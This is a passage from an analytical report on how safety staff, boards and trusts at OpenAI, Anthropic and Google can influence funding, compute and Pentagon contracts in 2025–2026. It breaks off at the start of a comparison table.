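The change could help safety staff because their manager no longer spends his days courting investors, but where deals are concerned it probably hurts them more than it helps. When the teams reported to Altman, their leaders had regular contact with the person negotiating with investors and data-centre builders, and might have heard what he was planning. Now they would have to seek out that information. Altman no longer oversees daily safety work, but he can still overrule it, because the Preparedness Framework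 makes him the final decision-maker on dangerous models unless he designates someone else.

In July, when the safety teams moved under Glaese, OpenAI also made different senior leaders responsible for different types of risk. The Financial Times described this as the end of the Preparedness team, which OpenAI denies. A spokesperson quoted by Constantin said the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

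Nobody appears to have lost a job, so the dispute is mostly over whether the new arrangement still counts as a team. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now sees all the risks, but Jain should if every leader reports to her. The arrangement could even improve the tests, since biologists would work with other biologists. But it makes Jain more important, because if each leader covers one subject and she is busy, concerns about how several risks combine, or about a contract that affects all of them, are less likely to come up.

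### What a stock-market listing could change

Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. Listed companies have to publish far more about their governance, risks and main contracts than private ones, so the public might learn from a listing what the committee's approval right covers.

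Going public might also make it harder for safety staff to hear about deals early. Anyone who knows about a large contract before it is announced could trade on that information, so listed companies usually tell as few people as possible. A safety team with no formal role in approving contracts would be easy to leave out.

Halting a release could immediately lower the value of the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI. That stake was worth roughly $190 billion after the March 2026 funding round, by one of Not For Private Gain's estimates. If investors responded to a halt by cutting OpenAI's valuation by 5%, the nonprofit would lose $9.5 billion on paper, more than nine times the $1 billion it had planned to give away in a year. Directors are not supposed to consider this when they decide on safety, but they and every employee with shares would still see the loss.

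A stock market listing would remove one source of pressure that worked against OpenAI's board in 2023. Employees' share sale that year depended on Thrive, which wanted Altman back. If employees could sell their shares on an exchange, no single investor could hold up their sales.

The nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares, which let it appoint and remove the company's directors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that these powers, and the committee's contract, will survive a listing. New shareholders could not take the special shares away, but the nonprofit's board may choose to give them up, which would free the company from the nonprofit's control. Nine of the board's 11 members are also directors of the company. The board would have to give California at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. The state could use that time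 to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense and prepare a legal challenge, but the memorandum does not require the state's consent.

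## Anthropic's trust, its scaling policy and its funding and computing deals

Anthropic, like OpenAI, uses a special class of shares to keep its business tied to its mission. Its seven co-founders all left OpenAI, partly over disputes like the one about Microsoft's 2019 contract. Dario Amodei found an unwelcome clause in that contract as the deal was closing. Anthropic, which he now runs, signs far larger deals. Nobody at Anthropic whose main job is safety has a publicly documented right to refuse such a deal. The board of directors can refuse, and an outside trust chooses most of the directors, so it matters how freely the trust can choose them and how early it learns of a deal.

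### Who chooses the trustees and the directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board picked the first five in 2023 after a year-long search, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. One of them was Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments, as Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explain. The three lawyers helped Anthropic design the trust. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview with Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power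 to Stop an AI Company?*

The trust holds Class T stock, a special class that lets it elect and remove directors. In 2023 it could elect only one of five directors. Its appointees became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board, according to the business ethics professor Kingston.

That majority lasted only a few weeks. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). This left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For at least four months, he and the two other directors chosen by shareholders could have approved a contract that every director chosen by the trust opposed.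 There is no sign the board ever split this way, but Anthropic was greatly expanding its computing contracts at the time.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November under a new structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before the listing, says the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove a majority of the board. The word "generally" matters because the trust elects only three of the seven directors by itself, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. It also nominates a fourth, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Reuters reports that Anthropic is putting Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on that committee.

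Shareholders elect the other three directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes in those elections. A majority of the seven co-founders decides how to cast the founders' votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so four founders can choose all three directors. If the trust's directors opposed a large contract and the shareholders' directors supported it, the jointly chosen director would decide. The trust would have nominated that director, who might well side with it, but it could not dismiss them for voting the other way.

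### What the trust can do about a deal

The trust must receive advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change Anthropic or its business. According to loops, who read the pre-listing charter, two examples are the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Neither example covers leasing a data centre or selling a small stake to a foreign fund. A $100 billion lease would affect the business, but the trust can insist on notice only if the charter covers that kind of action.

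If the trustees hear about a negotiation, they can request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, though Morley and colleagues note that Anthropic may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential information. The trustees could ask for the draft contract and, if they found a problem, try to persuade the directors to vote against it. They could also replace directors who refused to listen, but a contract due to close within days might leave no time for that.

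Some press accounts describe the trust as more powerful than this. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can block important decisions under rules Anthropic has not disclosed. That description may only mean that the trust's directors can outvote the others. But an unpublished agreement might also give the trust a consent right, which would let it stop some deals directly.

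The first explanation seems more likely, because Anthropic designed the trust to stay out of most business decisions. When it announced the trust, it wrote that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in "our ordinary commercial strategy". It expected them to focus mainly on extreme events, for instance by making sure that executives had reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks. A trustee could argue that contracts worth many years of revenue are not ordinary, but it is not clear that Anthropic had such contracts in mind.

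The trust can't dismiss the chief executive either. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed this in 2023, in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the 2026 filing. The week the spokesperson commented, investors and customers asked Anthropic whether it could suffer a crisis like OpenAI's. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a similar crisis could happen there. The directors can still fire Amodei, as OpenAI's directors fired Altman. The trust would have to act through them, which makes a sudden dismissal less likely but also makes it harder for the trust to stop a deal quickly.

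Anthropic's directors also have a weaker duty to put safety first than OpenAI's directors do. OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide a safety issue, while Anthropic's must balance those interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's directors could turn down a profitable data centre because it was insecure, and the company warns investors that it may give up opportunities for such reasons. But they could also lawfully decide that the profit was worth the risk.

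### How shareholders can change the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend the trust. The trustees and stockholders can amend it by agreement. The trustees and directors could also do so until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can amend it without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority grows over time.

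Anthropic justifies this last route on the grounds that the trust is an experiment. If only the trustees could change the rules, and they turned out to be incompetent or hostile to the company, nobody could correct the mistake. But stockholders could use the same route against trustees who were doing their job. Fortune (2026) called the investors' power a "kill switch". In 2024 the watchdog blog AI Lab Watch objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

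The charter by itself looked safer for the trust, since loops found that converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent, and concluded that any power to override the trustees must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement by early October 2026, so outsiders could not check how large a supermajority it required to override the trustees.

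The listing made the founders more important. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that they can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Anthropic created a separate class of shares for employees, which has no economic value and carries a vote on only a few matters, presumably including whether to overrule the trust. If so, ordinary staff have a formal vote on whether the trust keeps its powers, and they could protect it by refusing to side with the founders. But they could face the same kind of pressure as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, because many own Anthropic stock and would lose money if the trust blocked a deal that investors wanted.

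### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's safety staff work under the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which ties the safeguards the company must have to what its models can do. A Responsible Scaling Officer makes sure the company follows it. In the policy's 2024 and 2025 versions, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and the officer's duties included approving decisions to train or release models. The trust received the main safety reports before a release. Anthropic had to consult the trust before changing the policy, and the board approved the changes.

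The officer also had to review major contracts for consistency with the policy. This is probably the closest that any safety post at a leading AI company has come to a formal role in deals. But the policy limited the duty to "deployment partnerships", such as an agreement for a cloud company to sell access to Claude. Selling shares to a sovereign wealth fund or renting chips from another company does not count. The officer also only reviewed these contracts, whereas training and releasing models required the officer's approval. An unfavourable review might have stopped a partnership, but the policy did not require this.

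The officer could have had more influence over data centres through the policy's security rules. These required Anthropic to protect the weights of its more dangerous models from theft, and to document how it would do so when a model ran on another company's computers. An officer who thought a supplier's site was insecure could have tried to keep those models off it. As with OpenAI's committee and Abu Dhabi, that possibility might have led executives to consult the officer before signing a deal.

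The first two officers, Sam McCandlish and, from October 2024, Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders. A co-founder is much harder to ignore or dismiss than an ordinary employee, so the officer probably had more authority than the job description suggests. But Kaplan, who is also the chief science officer, was responsible for research that needs enormous amounts of compute and had a large stake in the company, so he does not meet Rosenbacke and colleagues' standard of independence. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the financial motive but does not remove it.

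### The February 2026 revision

Under the original policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough in time. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic committed to publishing a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks. It would still consider a delay if it believed it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

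Kaplan told TIME that stopping would not "actually help anyone" while competitors carried on. If the most careful company pauses, the less careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also gave practical reasons: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had done less than it had hoped, and no company could build some of the strongest security measures alone.

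Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told TIME that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. Even a crude fixed threshold provides such a moment. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary from July 2026, describes the old promise as a constraint that Anthropic placed on itself and then removed. It considers what else could make the company hold back a training run, including customers and compute suppliers, and concludes that only the trust might still do so.

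Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when the company made the promise with OpenAI already ahead of it. By the time of the revision, Anthropic had far more to lose by pausing. On 12 February, twelve days before the revision, it announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Anthropic's executives denied giving in to commercial pressure, and the timing alone does not show that any investor asked for the change. Investors would not have needed to ask, since everyone involved could see how much the company stood to lose.

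Under Anthropic's rules, the board had the final decision on the revision, and the trust had only a right to be consulted. The trust's appointees did not become a majority of the board until seven weeks later, so they could not have defeated the change by themselves. There is no public record of what the trustees advised.

The revision also weakened an argument safety staff could have made about deals. While Anthropic was promising to stop training if necessary, a safety researcher could ask that every large compute contract let the company stop without going bankrupt. That condition is harder to insist on now that the company no longer promises to pause on its own. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as confirming that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

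### Money from the Gulf

Anthropic's reputation for refusing Gulf money comes mainly from one decision in 2024. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake in Anthropic, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. Anthropic did not rule out buyers from the UAE, and an Abu Dhabi company bought about $500 million of the shares. Anthropic was therefore objecting to one government, not refusing money from authoritarian states in general.

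In July 2025 Amodei told employees on Slack that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message and published much of it. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and argued that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He conceded the decision would probably enrich dictators, which he called "a real downside". But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

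Amodei distinguished between taking a government's money and putting powerful technology under its control. He had opposed large AI data centres in the Gulf because a government that hosts the chips might seize them or steal the models. A purely financial investor gets a share of the profits but no access to the chips or models. He also said that Anthropic had wanted all AI companies to stay out of the region but had failed to bring that about, and was now at a disadvantage against rivals building there.

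That distinction is sound, since a fund with a small stake is less dangerous than a campus full of chips in Abu Dhabi, but it has a weakness that Amodei raised himself. An investor who might put in more money later has some soft power now, even without a vote, and could use it to ask for data centres. Amodei's plan was to see how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to such requests, and to refuse them if they came. This depends on the same executives resisting the pressure later, when they might need the next investment more. Anthropic was better placed to resist than the guardian in Weiss's example, because it had many investors and the guardian depended on one. Its stock-market listing has made it less dependent on any single fund.

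Critics outside the company accused Amodei of hypocrisy, because he had written that democracies should lead in AI and keep it from autocrats. In the message, he had predicted this accusation. The published evidence shows little about how Anthropic's employees reacted.

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in a $13 billion round that Anthropic announced on 2 September 2025, about six weeks after the message. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that also took part in OpenAI's Stargate venture, helped lead the $30 billion round in February 2026.

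Anthropic's chief executive told employees about the plan and his reasons for it before any of these investments became public, whereas OpenAI's staff had learned about ChipCo from a newspaper. Early notice gave Anthropic's staff time to object or look for another job, and such responses had probably helped stop OpenAI's countries plan in 2017. But Amodei was explaining a decision, not asking employees to approve it, and the published passages mention no vote or formal review. He may have consulted safety staff beforehand, since his message answers several objections in detail, but he could also have thought of those objections himself.

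The board would normally have to approve the sale of new shares, and in July 2025 the trust had chosen only two of its five directors. Those two could have argued against Gulf investors but not outvoted the other three. A small financial stake is unlike either action that "loops" lists as requiring notice to the trust, and the Responsible Scaling Officer's duty to review deployment partnerships did not cover it. Under the published rules, no safety body could have refused the money.

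### The SpaceX contract

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, from Elon Musk's SpaceX. The site had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk had built it to train Grok, a competitor to Claude, and in February he had called Claude "misanthropic and evil". Two weeks after the announcement the companies extended the deal to a second site, Colossus 2, and they kept amending it until October.

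| When the terms became public | Monthly payment at full capacity | Most that Anthropic could pay in total |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026, in SpaceX's prospectus | $1.25 billion | About $45 billion |
| September 2026, in a Reuters report on Anthropic's draft filing | — | $84.5 billion |
| October 2026, in Anthropic's public filing | About $3.1 billion | $120.5 billion |

The totals are maximums, because either company can leave early. Musk described the original agreement as a 180-day lease that either side could then cancel with 90 days' notice, according to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports from Anthropic's filing that, after later amendments, the fixed periods end in January and March 2027. The 90-day rule applies from then on.

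Verdict's *Anthropic secures $45bn SpaceX deal for Claude AI computing power* reports that Tom Brown, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief compute officer, announced the extension, and that Anthropic referred reporters to his posts. That suggests he led the work, though a contract of this size would normally also go to the chief executive and the board. The only publicly described vetting was by the supplier, SpaceX. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reports that Musk said he had spent considerable time with Anthropic's senior leaders and found that everyone he met "cared a great deal about doing the right thing".

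The public record does not show whether Anthropic's safety staff, its Responsible Scaling Officer or the trust reviewed the Colossus contract, or when most employees heard about it. This is only weak evidence that no review took place, since companies seldom announce internal reviews and reporters had little reason to ask about one. When a charter or policy does not mention a power, that is stronger evidence that the power does not exist, because these documents are meant to set out who can do what. The published rules gave the trust no clear right to be notified of a lease, and in the 2024 and 2025 versions of the scaling policy, the officer's duty to review contracts did not cover leases. A safety body may well have been consulted about the contract, but it probably could not have refused it. This remains uncertain mainly because the trust agreement has not been published.

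A reviewer would have had good reason to ask about the security of the model weights, because Anthropic was going to run its models in a competitor's buildings. Anthropic was also going to depend on a supplier who could withdraw the chips at short notice. If that happened, executives would have to decide quickly which work to cut, and the experience of OpenAI's superalignment team suggests that safety research might not get priority.

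Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to accept these risks. Paying customers were hitting usage limits, and some were moving to OpenAI's coding product. When the deal began, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on its coding tool for most paid plans.

### Whether SpaceX can take the chips back over harm

Some press accounts mention another term, which they call unconfirmed, that would let SpaceX reclaim the capacity if Anthropic's AI caused harm. Infobae and IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* both set out the cancellation terms from Anthropic's filing without mentioning such a clause, but short news stories could easily omit it.

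The clause would matter most before the fixed periods end, when SpaceX has no other reported way to leave early. After March 2027, SpaceX could cancel both agreements on 90 days' notice without proving harm, so a harm clause would help it only if it wanted the chips back sooner. If the clause exists, it gives a competitor a contractual right to cut off Anthropic's computing power because Anthropic's AI is dangerous. No safety team at Anthropic is known to have such a right. SpaceX would also benefit as a competitor from using it, which is a reason to doubt that it would do so only for safety.

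On 11 November an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts circulated online. According to the summary, the contract would not continue past mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite, Infobae reports. Neither company has announced a cancellation.

### What Anthropic owes

SpaceX is only one of Anthropic's suppliers. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic put its total spending commitments at about $900.9 billion, almost all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, it would take more than 13 years to earn $900.9 billion, before paying for anything else. That calculation assumes no growth. Revenue had risen by about 45% in three months, and Anthropic needs much of that growth to continue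 to meet its commitments.

Most of these commitments are less flexible than the SpaceX contract. Anthropic generally cannot cancel its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft unless the supplier seriously breaches them, and it must pay even for capacity it does not use. All three suppliers are also investors in Anthropic and compete with it. Anthropic's strategic partners mainly hold shares without ordinary voting rights, so their influence comes from the contracts rather than shareholder votes.

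Suppose that the $900.9 billion includes the SpaceX ceiling and that Anthropic has to pay the rest evenly over ten years, a period chosen only for illustration. It would owe about $78 billion a year even after leaving SpaceX, which is more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. A pause in training would not waste all of that, because the same chips can serve customers who use existing models. But customers might leave if competitors kept releasing better models, and Anthropic would still owe the same payments.

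The 90-day exit from the SpaceX contract is therefore useful for safety, whatever Anthropic's reasons for accepting it. From 2027 Anthropic could give up that capacity by paying for three more months, about $9.3 billion at the full rate. A safety team consulted about compute could reasonably ask for the same exit in other contracts, although suppliers would probably charge more.

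## The Pentagon contracts of 2026 at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

Between February and April 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had to decide whether the US military could use their AI for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, OpenAI accepted a day later, and Google accepted in April. Because the demands were so similar, the three decisions allow a better comparison of staff influence than most deals do. The comparison is imperfect because Google had two months to watch what happened to Anthropic.

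### What the Pentagon asked for

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. That September it insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses", according to an Anthropic court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, calls that phrase highly unusual.

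Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department wanted to do neither and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, according to WHEE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn't 'get to make operational decisions'*.

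If the Pentagon didn't want to do what the two limits ruled out, they should have constrained it little, but the two sides disagreed about what the law already prohibits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine millions of them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract for all lawful uses would allow this unless it included an exception.

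### Anthropic's refusal

Amodei published that statement on 26 February, a day before the Pentagon's deadline. The Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems and to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never applied to an American company. It had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards. Amodei wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede" to the request. He also noted that the Pentagon was treating Claude as a danger in one threat and as essential in another.

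The refusal was narrow. Claude already helped the military with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and Anthropic wanted that work to continue. Amodei did not permanently rule out fully autonomous weapons. He thought current AI was too unreliable for them and offered to help improve it.

The public evidence suggests that executives made the decision. Amodei signed the statement, which mentions no board vote, advice from the Long-Term Benefit Trust or finding by a safety team. He was still negotiating in person with a senior Pentagon official in early March. The directors probably discussed a threat this serious, but the trust had not yet appointed a majority of them. The Responsible Scaling Officer's review of deployment partnerships might have covered a military contract, but its purpose was to check compliance with a policy on catastrophic risks, and domestic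 surveillance is a different kind of problem.

Amodei gave his staff more detail in a 1,600-word memo, which leaked. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports his claim that, late in the talks, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Amodei wrote that this phrase exactly matched the use that worried Anthropic most. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. But his claim about the phrase is specific enough to check against the drafts if they are ever released.

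Reuters put the Pentagon's deals with major AI companies at up to $200 million each, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). That was about 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $19 billion at the time. The designation put much more revenue at risk, because about 80% came from business customers, some of which also worked for the Pentagon. Investors including the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq looked for ways to calm the dispute, and some complained about how Amodei had negotiated. None of them is known to have had the right to make him sign.

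Employees may have made it harder for Amodei to change his mind. By early March, Reuters was reporting that he could not appear to give in without alienating employees and customers who had come to Anthropic because of his stance. That gave staff some influence over the outcome, though they had no formal say in it. But there is no evidence that they had to push him to refuse in the first place.

### The designation in court

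The Pentagon carried out its threat on 4 March with two notices, each under a different law. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts and has so far won one case and lost the other.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the first designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government and had no real basis for believing it would sabotage its model.

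On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would add more and block work the military considered necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the government may not use this law to blacklist a supplier for openly enforcing its own limits, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

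The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, and the court does not appear to have decided by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

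If the September ruling stands, objecting to military work will become riskier for every AI company. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. A safety team that asks for a limit on military use would then be asking executives to risk being blacklisted as well as losing a contract.

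### OpenAI's contract

While Anthropic was arguing with the Pentagon, Altman told employees that OpenAI was negotiating its own contract, with the same limits Anthropic wanted, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. Nearly 50 OpenAI employees and 175 Google employees signed an open letter asking their leaders to stand together and refuse the Pentagon's demands. On Friday 27 February, hours after the talks with Anthropic collapsed, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon.

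OpenAI published part of the contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI said it had three red lines, Anthropic's two plus a ban on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It said it would enforce them by running the models only on its own cloud system, keeping control of its safety software, and involving its staff with security clearances.

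The contract's clause on weapons is weaker than the red line. It forbids using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Amodei objected in his memo that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, could change that policy by himself. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it.

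OpenAI also argued that fully autonomous weapons need a model on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only contract rules out. This is a good argument for a drone that has lost its radio link, but it is less convincing for target selection, since a model in a data centre could choose targets and send them to a weapon elsewhere. Amodei doubted that safety software could catch such misuse, because a model can't detect whether a human is checking its answers or whether the data it analyses belongs to Americans. He called such safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer, but his technical point is sound.

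In *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*, Gold quotes an anonymous employee who said many OpenAI employees thought the company had rushed a very important contract. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote publicly that he didn't think the deal "was worth it", though he was proud to work somewhere that let people say so.

On Monday 2 March, Altman announced new wording under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". This surveillance includes tracking people with data bought from companies, which was Amodei's example. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. There was no mention of autonomous weapons in the new wording.

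Jasmine Wang, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, responded that she wanted "independent legal counsel" to analyse the new language. Her request was sensible, because knowing how to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests doesn't help a safety researcher work out what "intentionally" excludes. Lawyers told the Financial Times that the word might still permit surveillance that the government described as incidental. Wang later shared some legal analyses that supported OpenAI and others that called the wording "weasel language". The published accounts don't say whether OpenAI gave her independent legal advice.

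Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and told a staff meeting on 3 March that rushing it had been a mistake. The next day OpenAI's head of US national security policy said the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated", with three months set aside to settle them. So OpenAI negotiated much of the safety arrangement after signing, when the Pentagon had less reason to make concessions.

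### Whether OpenAI's safety committee reviewed it

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could plausibly have blocked the deployment, but OpenAI has not said whether the committee saw the contract before Altman's team signed it. Not For Private Gain was still asking about this in September.

OpenAI said in its announcement that it had earlier stayed out of classified work because it "did not feel that our safeguards and systems were ready". It didn't say who decided that they now were. It promised that safety and alignment researchers would be "in the loop" while the military used the system. That promise gives them a part in carrying out the contract but not in approving it.

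If the committee approved the contract, it approved terms that Altman came to consider too hasty within days. If it didn't, either its approval right does not cover government contracts or OpenAI did not use that right for one of its most controversial deployments. The committee's members might have looked at the safeguards informally, which would be better than nothing. But a few part-time directors would have had little time to study a classified contract that executives were trying to finish by Friday.

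### Google before 2026

Google's staff had more experience of fighting military contracts than staff at OpenAI or Anthropic. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. TIME has reported that DeepMind's leaders obtained a promise that their technology would never be used by the military or for surveillance. Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit* reports that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told his biographer he had first "wanted to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless", meaning through guarantees that would hold whoever was in charge. He later decided to build trust with Google's leaders instead, so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety issue came up.

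The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's managers had spent years asking Google for a formal guarantee of independence through a separate legal structure, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. One idea was to borrow the legal form of a nonprofit. Google, which was paying for the research, ended the talks that year. After that, DeepMind's leaders had only whatever real authority Hassabis could get from his relationships at Google.

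In 2018, ordinary employees got Google to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 of them signed a petition against it, and several resigned. Google then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. The Pentagon carried on with Maven using other contractors, including Palantir and, until recently, Anthropic, so the protest probably had much less effect on the military than on Google.

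Google has since become less tolerant of such protests. In 2024 it fired more than two dozen workers who had protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis, who had once sought guarantees against military use, co-wrote the post explaining the change, citing global competition in AI.

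### Google's April contract

*Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes how Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher at DeepMind, tried to influence the Pentagon contract before Google signed it. More than 250 DeepMind employees signed a petition he organised to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean had publicly criticised mass surveillance, and at Turner's request he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

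Turner also wrote a 25-page counter-proposal that included contract language and a plan for a review body, which he hoped Dean would lead. He says experts in military and surveillance law praised it. Executives could have used its language directly in the negotiations. Turner sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but they apparently did not take it up before Google signed.

Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave, but didn't use that leverage. Nobody can test whether that would have worked. Dean left Google later in the year, but there is no public evidence that the contract was the reason.

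On Monday 27 April more than 600 employees sent a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to reject all classified work. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed it. The signatories argued that Google's staff could not find out how the military used AI on secret networks, so refusing was the only way to be sure Google was not involved in serious harm. Google signed the Pentagon contract at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

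Google did not tell its employees about the contract, and they learned of it from news stories that colleagues shared in group chats, Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports. The closest thing to an announcement was a note in a routine newsletter by Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, who supported a "consensus" on lawful use but did not mention a deal. According to Turner, senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign.

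The contract allows use of the AI for "any lawful governmental purpose". It says the AI is "not intended for, and should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI points out that "should not" creates no enforceable duty, unlike "shall not". The contract also "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

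| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract, as amended | Google's contract |
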